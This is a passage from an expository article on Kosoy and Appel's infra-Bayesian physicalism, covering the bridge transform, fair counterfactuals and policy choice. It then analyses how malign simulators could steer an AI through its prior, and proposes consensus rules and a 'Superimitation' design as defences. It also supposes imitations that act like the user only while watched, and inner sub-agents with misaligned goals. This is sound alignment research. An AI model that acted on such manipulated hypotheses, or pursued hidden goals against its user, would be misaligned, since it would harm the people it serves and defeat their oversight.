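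Kosoy and Appel therefore have the agent also hold beliefs about the outputs of programs. Let R be a finite set of programs and Σ a finite set of possible outputs. A computational universe is a function that assigns an output to every program in R, and Γ = Σ^R is the set of all such functions. If there are two programs and each outputs 0 or 1, Γ has four elements: 00, 01, 10 and 11. Only one element of Γ gives the correct output for every program, and the agent does not know which. *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism*, a later restatement and revision of the theory, gives examples of what the programs might compute: whether 13,872,901,381 is prime, what colour a certain square will have after a million steps of the Game of Life, or how a particular brain would respond to a particular sensory input.

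Some programs never halt and so have no output. Kosoy told Filan that she and Appel worried about this at first but then realized that it makes no difference. A computational universe assigns these programs an output anyway, and the agent remains uncertain about that output because no evidence will ever bear on it.

The second ingredient is a set Φ of physical states, each of which is a complete history of the universe across space and time. Each hypothesis has its own Φ. One hypothesis might use every possible history of a cellular automaton on a grid, while another might use histories of quantum fields, or of tennis balls and people. Physicalist hypotheses need not share any physical vocabulary, whereas a Cartesian agent's hypotheses must all be about the same observations.

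A physicalist hypothesis is a pair (Φ, Θ), where Θ is a joint belief about Γ and Φ. Suppose a computer is about to display the result of a long calculation. The agent does not know the result or what will appear on the screen, but it believes the two will match. The hypothesis represents what the machine computes only through this correlation, so nobody has to label the machine as a computer. The agent does not need to know the correlations in advance. Its prior covers hypotheses with every kind of correlation and with none, and gives more weight to simpler ones. Experience then narrows them down.

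Θ resembles a credal set, but its members are contributions instead of probability distributions. A contribution on a set X gives each element of X a weight of zero or more, and the weights add up to at most 1. The theory needs this freedom because its main operation deletes some cases, and the weights that remain may then add up to less than 1. Kosoy and Appel also work with losses in place of utilities, so the worst case is now the highest expected loss:

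Θ(f) = max over θ in Θ of Σ θ(z) f(z).

Weight missing from a contribution counts as zero loss. If losses are never negative, shrinking a contribution cannot raise its expected loss, so adding every smaller version of a set's contributions to the set does not change the worst case. Kosoy and Appel use homogeneous ultradistributions, which are closed convex sets of contributions that contain every smaller version of their members and at least one contribution whose weights add up to exactly 1. Any credal set becomes a homogeneous ultradistribution once all smaller versions of its members are added.

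### The bridge transform

The bridge transform turns a physicalist hypothesis into a belief about which programs the universe runs. It adds a third component, α, to each pair of a computational universe y and a physical state x. This component is a set containing all the computational universes that the physical state leaves open.

A computation is realized, or run by the universe, if α fixes its output. With two programs p and q, α = {00, 01} means that the physical state fixes p's output at 0 and leaves q's output open, so the universe runs p but not q. If α = {00}, it runs both, and if α = Γ, it runs neither. In an intermediate case such as α = {00, 11}, the physical state fixes that the two outputs are equal but not what they are. This could happen if the programs' only physical trace were a lamp that lights when their outputs agree.

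α leaves the value of 7 × 9 undetermined only if nothing anywhere depends on it. As *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* points out, this means that nobody has entered the problem into a working calculator, solved it mentally, or arranged 63 objects in a 7 by 9 grid. However, the physical state can narrow down a program's output even if the program doesn't run. For example, someone may conclude by rough reasoning that a simulated person would dislike an experience. This removes from α the computational universes in which she enjoys it, but leaves many that differ in how she reacts.

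The formal definition has two conditions. Let θ be a contribution on triples (y, α, x). It belongs to the bridge transform Br(Θ) if and only if:

1. θ(y, α, x) > 0 only where y ∈ α.
2. For every function s: Γ → Γ, pr(χ(s∗θ)) ∈ Θ.

In the second condition, s∗ replaces y with s(y) in every triple and leaves α and x unchanged. Then χ deletes the triples in which s(y) lies outside α, and pr drops α, which gives weights on pairs (y, x).

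The first condition requires the programs' actual outputs to be among those that the physical state leaves open. The second allows these outputs to be altered in any way that preserves the facts fixed by physics. For every alteration s, the cases that still agree with α must form a belief that was already in Θ.

A small example shows how this limits α. Suppose there are three computational universes, 1, 2 and 3, and two physical states, A and B. The agent thinks that A could occur with any of the three universes, but B only with 1 or 2. In state A, α can be as large as {1, 2, 3}, because changing 1 into 2 or 3 always gives a pair that the agent considers possible. In state B, α cannot contain 3, which means that B rules out computational universe 3. If α did contain 3, changing 1 into 3 would keep the output within α but produce the pair (3, B), which the agent considers impossible.

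If s leaves every y unchanged, the second condition requires that dropping α from any member of Br(Θ) gives a member of Θ. *Infra-Bayesian physicalism*, the first of the theory's two proof appendices, shows that every member of Θ arises in this way. The transform therefore leaves the agent's beliefs about outputs and physics unchanged and only adds beliefs about which programs run. The proof attaches the smallest possible set, α = {y}, to each pair (y, x) and checks that the result always satisfies both conditions. Since α = {y} means that every program in R runs, the transform never rules out that possibility.

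### A program with two outputs

Let R contain a single program, with output 0 or 1, and let the only physical fact be the colour of a lamp. If the output is 0, the lamp is red with probability 0.8 and green with probability 0.2. If the output is 1, the probabilities are 0.3 and 0.7. The agent has Knightian uncertainty about the output.

The answer depends on how far the two distributions overlap. The smaller of the two probabilities is 0.3 for red and 0.2 for green, so the overlap is 0.5. Statisticians more often use the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences:

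d = (|0.8 − 0.3| + |0.2 − 0.7|) / 2 = 0.5.

The overlap is always 1 − d, which is 0.5 here. According to Proposition 2.6 of the theory, it is also the highest probability that the program is unrealized.

Readers can check this figure against the definition. The table shows a contribution in which the output is 0 and the program is unrealized with probability 0.5. The last column shows what happens when s changes the output to 1.

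| Output | α | Lamp | Weight | After changing the output to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | {0} | red | 0.5 | deleted, since 1 is not in α |
| 0 | {0, 1} | red | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| 0 | {0, 1} | green | 0.2 | 0.2 |

Before the change, the weights add up to 0.8 for red and 0.2 for green, as they should for output 0. After it, they add up to 0.3 for red and 0.2 for green. For output 1, Θ allows up to 0.3 for red and 0.7 for green, so the contribution passes. Its total weight is now only 0.5, which is why the theory needs contributions.

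No contribution can have a total weight above 0.5. Changing the output to 1 would move any weight on a red lamp with the output left open onto a pair that Θ limits to 0.3, so that weight can be at most 0.3. Changing the output to 0 likewise limits the weight on a green lamp with the output left open to 0.2.

The following mechanism would give the same numbers. In half of all cases, the lamp lights up by chance, red 60 percent of the time and green 40 percent, whatever the program does. In the other half, it displays the output, with red for 0 and green for 1. The chance of red is then 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 = 0.8 if the output is 0, and 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3 if the output is 1. The program is sure to run only in the cases where the lamp displays its output.

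If the lamp had the same probabilities for both outputs, the overlap would be 1, and the program might not run. If the lamp were always red for 0 and always green for 1, the overlap would be 0, and the program would certainly run.

### Why only one side has a limit

The 0.5 is a maximum. The same set contains contributions in which the program always runs, so the probability that it runs can be anywhere from 0.5 to 1.

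Kosoy and Appel want this asymmetry because a more detailed description of the world may reveal more computation. Suppose that the lamp is also warm whenever the output is 0 and cold whenever it is 1. An agent that knows only about colours assigns a probability of up to 0.5 to the program not running. Once its description includes temperature, the two distributions no longer overlap, and the program certainly runs. If the agent had earlier been sure that the program was not running, it would have been wrong. Since a still finer description is always conceivable, the agent can be certain that a program runs but never that it does not. This is why the first version of the theory needed the monotonicity principle, under which running more computations can never make things worse. The 2025 revision drops this principle.

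A more detailed description does not always reveal more computation. If somebody writes the lamp's colour in a notebook, the notebook depends on the program only through the colour, so adding the notebook to the description does not change which programs run. The first appendix proves this in general.

The line between computation and physics is also somewhat flexible, because an agent may count the outputs of some programs as part of the physical state. The second appendix of *Infra-Bayesian physicalism* (Kosoy, 2021) compares three ways of handling such outputs when working out which other programs run. Counting them as physics gives at least as much information as ignoring them, and counting them as computation and then filling in their values gives at least as much as counting them as physics.

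The agent must also apply the transform before it averages over hypotheses. Suppose that under one hypothesis the lamp is red for 0 and green for 1, and under another it is green for 0 and red for 1. The program certainly runs under each of them. But in an even mixture of the two, the lamp is red half the time whatever the output, so the program could seem to be idle. The average has destroyed the information about what the colours mean. Kosoy and Appel therefore transform each hypothesis Θ_i separately, drop its physical states, and only then average with the prior weights ζ_i:

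Br(ζ ⋉ Θ) = Σ ζ_i pr(Br(Θ_i)).

Here pr drops x and keeps the pairs (y, α). Dropping x also lets the agent combine hypotheses about fields with hypotheses about tennis balls. Their physical states have nothing in common, but every hypothesis now yields a belief about the same programs.

### Why ordinary probabilities fail

The lamp calculation depended on Knightian uncertainty about the program's output. To see why, suppose the lamp is a fair coin toss unrelated to the program. With Knightian uncertainty, the overlap is 1 and the program may well be idle, as it should be.

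Suppose the agent instead gives output 0 a probability of 0.99 and output 1 a probability of 0.01. Let w be the total weight, in some member of the transform, of the cases in which the physical state does not determine the output. Changing the output to 1 in all these cases gives output 1 a weight of at least w. But Θ allows output 1 a weight of at most 0.01, so w cannot exceed 0.01. The program therefore counts as almost certainly running, although nothing physical depends on it. If the two outputs are equally likely, the limit on w is 0.5, which is still wrong for an unconnected lamp. If the agent is certain of the output, the limit is 0.

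The test requires that changing an output should turn one belief in Θ into another. This is almost impossible when Θ contains only a single probability distribution, so an ordinary Bayesian who asks whether the universe is running 2 + 2 will always conclude that it is. The difficulty is greater for the agent's own code. To compare two actions, the agent must suppose that its code returns one or the other, but a precise prediction of its own behaviour would make most of these suppositions nearly impossible.

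The case of certainty raises a doubt about whether realization is objective. If a hypothesis contains a mathematical fact, that fact counts as physically realized in every state, even though the hypothesis is only the agent's belief. Kosoy and Appel reply that the agent is itself a physical thing. Once it has learned the hypothesis, its memory depends on the fact, so the fact has left a physical trace. A second agent that knows the first to be a rational physicalist would have to agree. They present this as a suggestion and want a formal theorem on when such agents must agree.

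### Looking for its own source code

Let G be the agent's program, which takes a history h (the sequence of the agent's actions and observations so far) and outputs the next action. The set R contains programs that compute G(h) for each h, so every computational universe specifies a complete policy for the agent. The agent can obtain its own code by quining, a standard trick that lets a program reproduce its own text.

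Kosoy gave Filan the example of an agent that wants to know whether a hypothesis predicts that it will see a red room. If it sees one, it will raise its left or right hand. The agent compares how the universe would be if G returned "left" on that input with how it would be if G returned "right". If the two differ, the universe runs G with a red room as input, which is what it means for the hypothesis to predict that the agent sees one. The hypothesis never has to specify which quantum fields make up the agent's eye.

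The agent chooses a policy in advance instead of revising its hypotheses as observations come in. It still acts as if it had learned from an observation, because its choice of response to that observation matters only in universes that run G on it. Suppose it assigns probability 0.9 to a universe that runs G only on a green room, and 0.1 to one that runs G only on a red room. Its decision about what to do in a red room makes no difference in the first universe, so it chooses the action that is best in the second, just as a Bayesian would after seeing red and ruling out the first hypothesis.

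For the same reason, a hypothesis under which the agent does not exist has no influence on its choices. Hypotheses that predict enormous numbers of copies, which together see everything there is to see, usually have little influence too, because everything happens whatever the agent does. The agent therefore gives most attention to hypotheses that predict both its existence and something definite about what it will experience. A physicalist agent can treat its own existence as evidence for a theory of its origins, which a Cartesian agent cannot do because it takes its existence for granted. Kosoy and Appel's example is evolution, which explains why we exist and also helps us predict that heavy use of antibiotics will produce resistant bacteria.

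The number of copies of the agent with the same history makes no difference. Kosoy defends this by imagining an AI running on two servers in different rooms, which most people would count as two copies. She then moves the servers into the same room, and finally replaces them with a single machine that computes every byte twice to guard against cosmic-ray errors. The number of copies becomes unclear along the way, and in her view there was never a fact about it. Copies with different histories do make a difference, and a hypothesis may well predict that the universe runs G on both a red room and a green one.

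*Interpreting Quantum Mechanics in Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* applies the method to a toy agent, made up of a policy and a memory tape, that interacts with a quantum system. The hypothesis gives every measurable quantity its usual quantum probabilities but does not specify the correlations between them. The agent also has complete Knightian uncertainty about its own policy. From these assumptions, the bridge transform produces beliefs about which versions of the agent, with which observations on their tapes, exist in the universe.

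### Real memories and false ones

To evaluate a policy π, the agent assumes its code follows π and looks for the worst case. The simplest way to do this would be to keep only the pairs (y, α) in which G returns the action π(h) for every history h, but this would make the agent responsible for copies of itself that somebody has started with false memories.

An agent might remember eating a certain mushroom a thousand times without harm. Under one of its hypotheses, someone built a copy of it this morning with exactly these memories, in a place where the mushroom is poisonous. If the agent must also choose for that copy, its memories do not settle whether the mushroom is safe, because the copy has the same ones. An agent that had to account for such copies could not learn anything reliably.

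Kosoy and Appel therefore define a "fair" counterfactual, which makes the agent answerable only for what it does on the basis of real memories. Write G_y(h) for the action that G returns on h according to the computational universe y. The set H(y, α) of real histories contains h if it meets two conditions:

1. For every earlier stage g of h, after which h records the action a, G_{y′}(g) = a for every y′ in α.
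2. Some complete history that begins with h is consistent with y.

The fair counterfactual for π is then

C(π) = {(y, α) : y ∈ α, and G_y(h) = π(h) for every h in H(y, α)}.

The first condition is that the universe ran the agent's code at every earlier stage of the history and that the code returned the recorded action each time. The copy with the mushroom memories fails because nobody ran the code on the thousand earlier occasions, so α does not determine what it would have done. The condition also excludes copies that remember actions the agent would never have taken. The agent treats whatever such copies do as part of the outside world. Sleep or general anaesthesia does not violate the condition, because the sequence of observations and actions resumes where it stopped.

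This does not exclude all simulations. A step-by-step simulation of the agent's whole life runs its code at every stage, so the agent's memories are real by this definition. If the simulation starts partway through that life, the agent's memories of the earlier part are not real, because the simulation never ran the code for it.

The second condition concerns the agent's computer. Kosoy and Appel assume that the agent can run programs on an external machine and see the results. If the machine outputs 42 for 7 × 9, the agent's history conflicts with any computational universe in which the product is 63, and the agent is not answerable for what it does next in those universes. Without this condition, the agent could not learn from the machine, because it would have to allow for every possible malfunction. Kosoy and Appel call the whole definition tentative.

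### Choosing a policy

The loss L(y, α) depends on what programs output and on which of them run. The loss of a policy is the worst case among the beliefs that agree with the fair counterfactual:

L_pol(π) = max Σ θ(y, α) L(y, α),

where the maximum runs over the contributions θ in Br(ζ ⋉ Θ) that put all their weight on C(π). The agent chooses the policy for which this number is lowest.

Suppose the agent cares only about a program q, which simulates a garden. The loss is 0 if the universe runs q and 1 if it does not. The agent sees a light and presses a left or a right button. Under hypothesis A, which has a prior weight of 0.75, the right button does nothing and the left button starts a machine that runs q and displays the result, but the machine fails to start one time in five. Under hypothesis B, which has a prior weight of 0.25, the left button does nothing and the right button starts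 a machine that never fails.

If the agent presses left under A, the display depends on q's output in four cases out of five, so q runs in those. In the fifth case, nothing depends on q, and in the worst case it does not run. The expected loss is 0.2. Under B, pressing left brings a loss of 1. The two policies therefore compare as follows:

L_pol(left) = 0.75 × 0.2 + 0.25 × 1 = 0.4

L_pol(right) = 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 0 = 0.75

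The agent presses left.

Loss is defined in terms of computations rather than objects such as gardens because each hypothesis has its own physical states, and no fundamental physics includes gardens among its basic terms. An agent that valued gardens as physical objects would need each hypothesis to include a rule for finding gardens among its quantum fields, which would be another bridge rule. Kosoy and Appel instead express such goals through a program that simulates a world containing gardens, and the agent wants the universe to run that program. A selfish agent can refer to its own code in the same way, and want the universe to run G on inputs that describe pleasant experiences.

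The formula also provides a way to grade agents, since an agent's code determines its policy. Kosoy and Appel define an agent's physicalist intelligence as −log P, where P is the probability that a policy drawn at random from some baseline does at least as well as the agent's own. If only one random policy in 1,024 does at least as well, the agent's intelligence is 10, using logarithms to base 2. There is no obvious physicalist version of AIXI at the top of this scale, because AIXI is uncomputable and so has no finite source code to look for.

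### The covered camera

The towel over the camera is an example of the "problem of privilege", which *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* gives as the main motivation for the whole theory.

A Cartesian agent needs few extra bits to describe the hypothesis that physics changes when every pixel goes black, because its bridge rule already picks out the pixels. If, for illustration, the bridge rule takes 200 bits and adding "if all the pixels are black, physics changes" takes another 20, the agent considers this hypothesis only 2^20 (about a million) times less likely than ordinary physics, which needs the same bridge rule. Each such hypothesis is unlikely, but there are many, one for every simple pattern the camera might show, and no observation can rule out a given one until its pattern appears.

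A physicalist hypothesis has no bridge rule to build on. Its laws describe fields and particles, so for a law to change when a certain camera goes dark, the hypothesis must specify that camera among all the other matter in the universe. In this example, the change would take all 220 bits to specify. The odds against it are 2^220 to 1, or about 10^66 to 1, so a physicalist agent treats the towel over the lens as an ordinary piece of cloth, as a physicist would.

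Physicalist hypotheses also describe programs, so one of them could state the exception more briefly by tying the change in physics to the agent's code. The laws would change wherever the universe runs G on an all-black image. The hypothesis would then have to spell out G, so Kosoy and Appel put the penalty at roughly the complexity of the agent's own source code. For a program that cannot be compressed below a megabyte, the penalty would be about 8 million bits. An agent with a very short program would have much less protection.

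The protection would also weaken if the agent valued physical objects directly. Each hypothesis would then contain a rule for finding, say, paperclips among the quantum fields. Kosoy and Appel point out that a hypothesis could use this rule to specify, in only a few more bits, that the fine-structure constant doubles once every paperclip is red.

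## The physicalist case that simulators lose their advantage

A Cartesian agent favours the simulators' hypothesis because that hypothesis avoids most of the complexity penalty for a bridge rule. Kosoy and Appel argue that a physicalist agent never applies this penalty, so simulators cannot gain an advantage by avoiding it.

### The budget without a bridge rule

In the illustrative budget for a Cartesian agent, the true hypothesis cost 500 bits: 300 for the physics of our universe and 200 for the bridge rule to the AI's sensors. The malign hypothesis cost 400. A physicalist agent finds itself by looking for its own code G, so for this agent the true hypothesis costs only 300 bits. If the malign hypothesis still cost 400, the odds would be

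2^(−300) / 2^(−400) = 2^100

to 1 in favour of the truth, the exact reverse of the Cartesian result.

This comparison overstates physicalism's advantage, because the malign hypothesis also gets shorter. It no longer needs a rule for extracting output from the simulators' universe, since the agent cares only whether that universe runs G and on what inputs. Suppose the 400 bits consisted of 280 for the simulators' physics, 40 for the extraction rule and 80 for singling out this target among the 2^80 that interest them. Without the extraction rule, the malign hypothesis is 360 bits long, and the odds in favour of the true hypothesis are 2^60 to 1, or about 10^18 to 1.

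The 80 bits may also shrink. A Cartesian hypothesis has to specify one stream of output, however many the simulators produce. A physicalist agent finds its code wherever it runs, so if the simulators simulate 2^k of their targets, the hypothesis needs only about 80 − k bits to describe a history in which ours is among them. The two hypotheses would be level with 2^60 simulations, or with just one if the simulators could narrow their list to 2^20 targets. The anthropic update therefore still helps simulators, because it lets them ignore worlds where nothing important depends on a prediction.

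Kosoy and Appel give no figures of this kind. They grant that attacks on physicalist agents remain possible, and claim only that malign hypotheses are "not overwhelmingly likely compared to the true hypothesis". Without the bridge rule, the comparison is between two descriptions of universes, and either could be shorter.

Kosoy told Filan that, under the ordinary Cartesian hypothesis, it is a "completely random fact" that the AI is this agent and not another. The simulation hypothesis explains this fact, because the simulators chose the agent they wanted to attack. A physicalist agent starts with the knowledge that it is the program G, so it has no such coincidence to explain.

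Before physicalism, Kosoy sketched a prior that might have had the same effect for a Cartesian agent. It draws the physics from the Solomonoff prior and passes the output through a randomly wired finite-state machine, usually a very large one, that serves as the bridge rule. Every hypothesis gets ample room for a complex bridge rule, so simulators gain little by needing a simpler one. Christiano had considered a similar scheme and found that it favoured giant universes that run every computation and leave the bridge rule to select the right one. Kosoy replied that a random machine is very unlikely to select it. If the machine has about m states and the program to be selected is n bits long, the probability is roughly m^(−n), far below the 2^(−n) that the Solomonoff prior would give the program directly.

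### Universes that run everything, and universes without the agent

Giant universes are a problem for physicalists too. A short program can run all other programs by cycling through them a few steps at a time. If this program takes 50 bits, then as a hypothesis about the universe it would be 2^250 times as probable as our own physics. It also runs G on every possible history. Unlike a Cartesian agent, a physicalist agent does not have to add a long rule to find its own observations in the output.

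Like other hypotheses that predict vast numbers of copies, this one usually has no effect on what the agent does, because the loss is normally the same for every policy. Suppose the agent gives the giant universe a weight of 0.999, with a loss of 0.6 in all cases, and gives our universe a weight of 0.001. In our universe, pressing a left button brings a loss of 0.2 and pressing a right button a loss of 0.7:

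L_pol(left) = 0.999 × 0.6 + 0.001 × 0.2 = 0.5996

L_pol(right) = 0.999 × 0.6 + 0.001 × 0.7 = 0.6001

The agent presses left, as it would if it had never considered the giant universe. An ideal agent compares such totals exactly, so the same holds at odds of 2^250 to 1. Kosoy and Appel mention an exception, which they consider contrived, where the loss depends only on the agent's actions. Policies can then differ even in a universe where everything happens.

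A universe that never runs G has no influence on the agent's choices, so simulators gain nothing by running only a crude imitation of the agent. They have to run G itself, from the beginning of the agent's history, because the agent disregards copies with false memories. Running G on a vast range of different histories would not help them either.

### Why the agent still needs a consensus rule

A malign hypothesis can do harm even when the agent thinks it is probably false. Suppose the true hypothesis has a weight of 0.7 and a malign one has 0.3. In reality, action A brings a loss of 0.5 and action B a loss of 0.4. In the simulation, A brings no loss and B brings a loss of 1. The expected loss is 0.35 for A and 0.58 for B, so the agent chooses A, as the simulators want, although B is better in reality.

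Kosoy and Appel therefore propose to combine physicalism with a consensus rule, which acts only where all sufficiently probable hypotheses agree and otherwise defers. Kosoy had earlier sketched such a rule for a machine that predicts a person's yes-or-no choices. It assumes that every hypothesis makes definite predictions, that the true one has a prior probability of at least δ, and that the malign ones together have at most ε. The machine discards every hypothesis with a probability below δ. At each step, let p_0 be the total prior weight of the surviving hypotheses that predict 0, and p_1 the weight of those that predict 1. The machine then follows three instructions:

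1. If p_0 > p_1 + ε, or if no surviving hypothesis predicts 1, output 0.
2. If p_1 > p_0 + ε, or if no surviving hypothesis predicts 0, output 1.
3. Otherwise, ask the person.

The margin of ε is there because malign hypotheses can add at most ε to either side. A side that leads by more than ε would still lead without the malign hypotheses.

The number of questions is at most about log(1/ε) + ε/δ. While the total surviving weight is much larger than ε, the machine asks only when the two sides are almost equal, so each answer eliminates about half the weight. Once the total falls to about ε, at most about ε/δ hypotheses remain, and each answer eliminates at least one. If ε is 1/100 and δ is 1/10,000, the machine asks roughly a hundred questions.

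The ratio ε/δ compares the probability of the malign hypotheses with that of the true one. In the Cartesian budget it is at least 2^100, which allows for about 10^30 questions, or 4 × 10^22 years of questions at one per second. Raising the threshold for discarding hypotheses makes the problem worse. If the machine considers only hypotheses with a probability of at least one in a million, it discards the true one. If the remaining malign hypotheses then agree on a false prediction, the machine acts on it without asking anyone. Kosoy and Appel therefore need physicalism to reduce the ratio before a consensus rule can work.

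Christiano accepted Kosoy's count of the questions but thought there was a significant probability that the ratio was 2^100 or more. He expected the number of questions to grow with the square of the ratio when people's choices involve chance, since a malign hypothesis could then mislead through many small shifts in probability. He also doubted that efficient algorithms would keep many hypotheses running when one would be enough. Finally, he doubted that waiting is always safe, because many careful systems might all stop to ask at the same moment.

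Kosoy answered the worry about the ratio with a dilemma. If the laws of our universe are not much shorter to describe as part of a malign simulation, the ratio should be small. If they are, the simulation hypothesis explains something about physics that nothing else does, such as the values of certain constants, and we are very probably in a simulation. In that case, she wrote, AI risk would be "the least of our troubles".

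Christiano replied that this assumes a close match between the prior that programmers write down and the beliefs they would hold on reflection. Simulators would look for mismatches, such as a prior that ignores the anthropic update. Kosoy thinks that simulators cannot exploit most mismatches. A bias in the prior favours simulators whose own universe fits the bias. Simulators who evolved in such a universe will tend to share the bias and to target other universes that fit it. If our universe fits the bias, the bias also helps the true hypothesis, and if it doesn't, they have little reason to target us. This is a reasonable answer when the mismatch comes from an arbitrary choice of programming language. It is weaker against the anthropic update, because simulators who concentrate on important decisions gain an advantage over the true hypothesis in any language.

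### How a vocabulary of values would let the simulators back in

A physicalist agent would lose much of this protection if it valued physical objects such as paperclips, because every hypothesis would then need a map from its own physical states to the terms that define the agent's values. Kosoy and Appel point out that simulators could make the map for their hypothesis much shorter than the map for the true hypothesis.

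Suppose finding paperclips among the quantum fields of our universe takes 150 bits. The true hypothesis then takes 300 + 150 = 450 bits. The simulators keep a record of every paperclip in their simulation and write it into the simplest physical quantities they control. A map that reads this record might take only 10 bits, so the malign hypothesis takes 360 + 10 = 370 bits. The odds are now 2^80 to 1 in favour of the simulation. Although the agent needs no bridge rule to find itself, it still needs one to find what it cares about, and the simulators can shorten that rule in the same way.

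Kosoy and Appel address this by assigning value to computations, so no hypothesis has to supply its own map. Suppose the agent's designers want it to produce diamonds. They choose a theory of physics in which "diamond" is defined, and write programs that calculate how matter behaves under that theory. A history full of diamonds counts as real if the universe runs the calculations that make up that history. The designers describe the theory once, in the loss function, so the length of that description does not affect the relative odds of the hypotheses.

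Simulators can still promise to run the computations that the agent values, but they can't make their hypothesis shorter by writing results in a convenient place. The remedy was incomplete when Kosoy and Appel proposed it, because they did not know how to define the loss if the chosen theory of physics involves chance. The designers must also decide what to count as a diamond. Definitions based on chemical properties and on molecular structure may pick out the same things in our universe but different things in another.

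### Two agents and one simulation

Kosoy's second line of defence does not depend on which hypothesis is shorter. It starts from Robert Aumann's 1976 theorem that two people with the same prior must have the same opinion if each knows the other's opinion, knows that the other knows, and so on. Kosoy described the attack to Filan as a failure of this kind of agreement, in which an AI and its user see much the same evidence but only the AI concludes that it is in a simulation.

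Cartesian agents can disagree in this way even if they use the same formula for their priors, because each applies it to its own actions and observations. In *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, Kosoy gives the example of two agents, Alice and Bob, where Alice is much more influential. Simulators have more reason to simulate Alice's point of view than Bob's, so she thinks it more likely than he does that she is in a simulation. Even if both come to believe they are in simulations, they will often believe in different simulators, because Alice's would need a motive to simulate her and Bob's would need a motive to simulate him.

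Under the same illustrative budget, Alice can be almost certain of the simulation while Bob is almost certain that it doesn't exist, even though they live in the same world and use the same formula. The true hypothesis takes 500 bits for each of them. Alice's simulation hypothesis takes only 400, because the simulators write her observations where a 40-bit rule can find them. Nobody has written out Bob's observations. If his hypothesis has to extract them from the inner workings of Alice's simulation, that step might take 240 bits instead of 40, which brings his total to 600.

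| Agent | True hypothesis | Simulation made for Alice | Odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cartesian Alice | 500 bits | 400 bits | 2^100 to 1 for the simulation |
| Cartesian Bob | 500 bits | 600 bits | 2^100 to 1 against it |
| Physicalist Alice | 300 bits | 360 bits | 2^60 to 1 against it |
| Physicalist Bob | 300 bits | 360 bits | 2^60 to 1 against it |

Physicalist agents weigh the same descriptions of the same universes. Suppose that in universe A, simulators reproduce everything Alice sees. Alice observes Bob closely, so the simulators also have to run Bob's code on the inputs he would receive. Bob is a physicalist, so he expects to experience any universe that runs his code, even if the simulation was made for someone else. He and Alice therefore give universe A similar credence.

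Kosoy generalizes this into the Physicalist Agreement Conjecture, which nobody has proved. Under the conjecture, two physicalist agents in the same universe will converge to similar beliefs if they start with similar priors and share most of their evidence. "Beliefs" has to mean something observable in the agents' behaviour, because the physicalist theory has no rule for updating and so does not define what an agent believes after seeing evidence.

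Physicalist Alice and Bob can agree and both be wrong. If the simulation hypothesis took 280 bits to specify and the true hypothesis took 300, they would both favour the simulation by about a million to one. The conjecture only rules out simulation hypotheses that convince one of them but not the other. This is still useful when one of them is an AI and the other is the person it works for.

### What agreement does for Superimitation

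Kosoy wants to use the conjecture in a design for aligned AI called Physicalist Superimitation, which she has since renamed Computational Superimitation. Superimitation means taking another agent's policy and pursuing the same goals more effectively. The design is still informal. In its simplest version, according to *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, the AI goes through these steps for every hypothesis about the universe:

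1. It lists the agents in that universe. The bridge transform gives the programs that run, and a separate measure picks out those whose behaviour makes sense as the pursuit of a fairly simple goal.
2. It looks for the user, an agent in a short and tight causal loop with the AI early in the AI's history. For example, a person in the same room can read everything the AI prints, while the AI watches the person through a camera. If it finds no user or more than one, it discards the hypothesis.
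3. It works out the user's utility function from the user's program as it was before the AI began to influence it. This removes any incentive to change the user into someone easier to please.

The AI then chooses the policy with the highest expected utility, counting under each hypothesis the utility of the user it found there.

Kosoy would call such an AI aligned if it approximately maximizes the user's utility as judged by the user's own beliefs. This doesn't limit the AI to what the user knows, since it can start from the same beliefs and gather more evidence. But if it starts from very different beliefs, it may act on a hypothesis that the user would never accept, such as a malign simulation. The agreement conjecture is meant to exclude this. If it holds, then the user should also take seriously any simulation that the AI does, and because the user is in that simulation too, the AI will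 still serve the user's goals.

The first version of the design filtered hypotheses more directly. The AI was to classify every agent involved in its creation and discard any hypothesis in which one of them looked malign. Kosoy later thought that agreement might make this classifier unnecessary. The AI would still discard hypotheses with no user or several, and simulators might try to exploit this step by creating a tighter causal loop between themselves and the AI, so that it mistakes them for the user. Kosoy answers that their simulation must reproduce the real exchanges between the AI and the user, or the AI will notice the difference. The simulators therefore can't remove the user from the loop, and if they join it, the AI finds two users and discards the hypothesis.

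### Where agreement could fail

The argument about Alice and Bob works only if the simulation is detailed enough to run both agents' code. If the simulators only want to fool an AI that sees its user through a camera and a keyboard, a rough imitation of the user might be enough. Their universe would then run the AI's code but not the user's. The AI would take the hypothesis seriously while the user ignored it, so they would disagree again.

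Kosoy doubts that a rough imitation could pass as the real user, since the AI must be unable to tell the simulation from reality. If one could, she suggests letting the AI accept rough simulations as users, which would keep it from losing track of the user. The risk is that simulators could design an imitation that has different goals but behaves like the user whenever the AI is watching. Kosoy has suggested that any imitation good enough to count as an agent might need to have goals similar to the user's, but she expects that settling this will take more mathematics.

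The conjecture also covers only physicalists, and people may not be physicalists. Kosoy is undecided about whether to model them as physicalist or Cartesian agents. If people are Cartesian, a physicalist AI might avoid being misled by simulators and still disagree with its user about what kind of universe they are in. One alternative is what she calls a transcartesian agent, an AI whose hypotheses give the user, rather than the AI, a privileged position. She says this idea is at a very early stage.

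Even two physicalists may start with different priors. Kosoy expects a person's prior and an AI's to differ much as two versions of the Solomonoff prior written in different programming languages do. If the languages disagree by 30 bits about the relative lengths of two hypotheses, the prior odds differ by a factor of 2^30, or about a billion. Evidence can normally overcome this difference, but not while a simulation still matches reality exactly.

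Traps make this dangerous because the AI may take an irreversible step before the first false prediction is discovered. Kosoy concedes that differences between priors matter in a world with traps, though "perhaps not critically". As a fallback, she would change the design so that the AI relies more on the prior it infers for the user.

In an earlier version of the conjecture, Kosoy wondered whether the two agents might also need similar utility functions. This would make the argument for Superimitation circular, because the AI is supposed to adopt the user's goals because the two agree about the world, but they would agree only if the AI already had those goals. She thought the circularity might be resolved favourably, but could also reduce the argument to "a useless tautology". The 2023 statement of the conjecture does not include this condition.

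A Cartesian AI might also discover physicalism as one of its hypotheses. Kosoy told Filan that AIXI cannot do this, because it has no finite source code for a physicalist hypothesis to refer to. An agent that can run programs on an external computer might manage it if the computer can run a short version of the agent's own code. She thinks this could reduce the simulators' advantage, but it creates another danger, because the hypothesis that does the physicalist reasoning would itself be an agent inside the AI. Its goal might be something like making accurate predictions to keep its own weight high. Two such agents inside different AIs would have different goals, so the agreement argument would not cover them. Kosoy suspects they could be badly misaligned with users, though she has not worked out an example.

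### Malign programs that the agent runs itself

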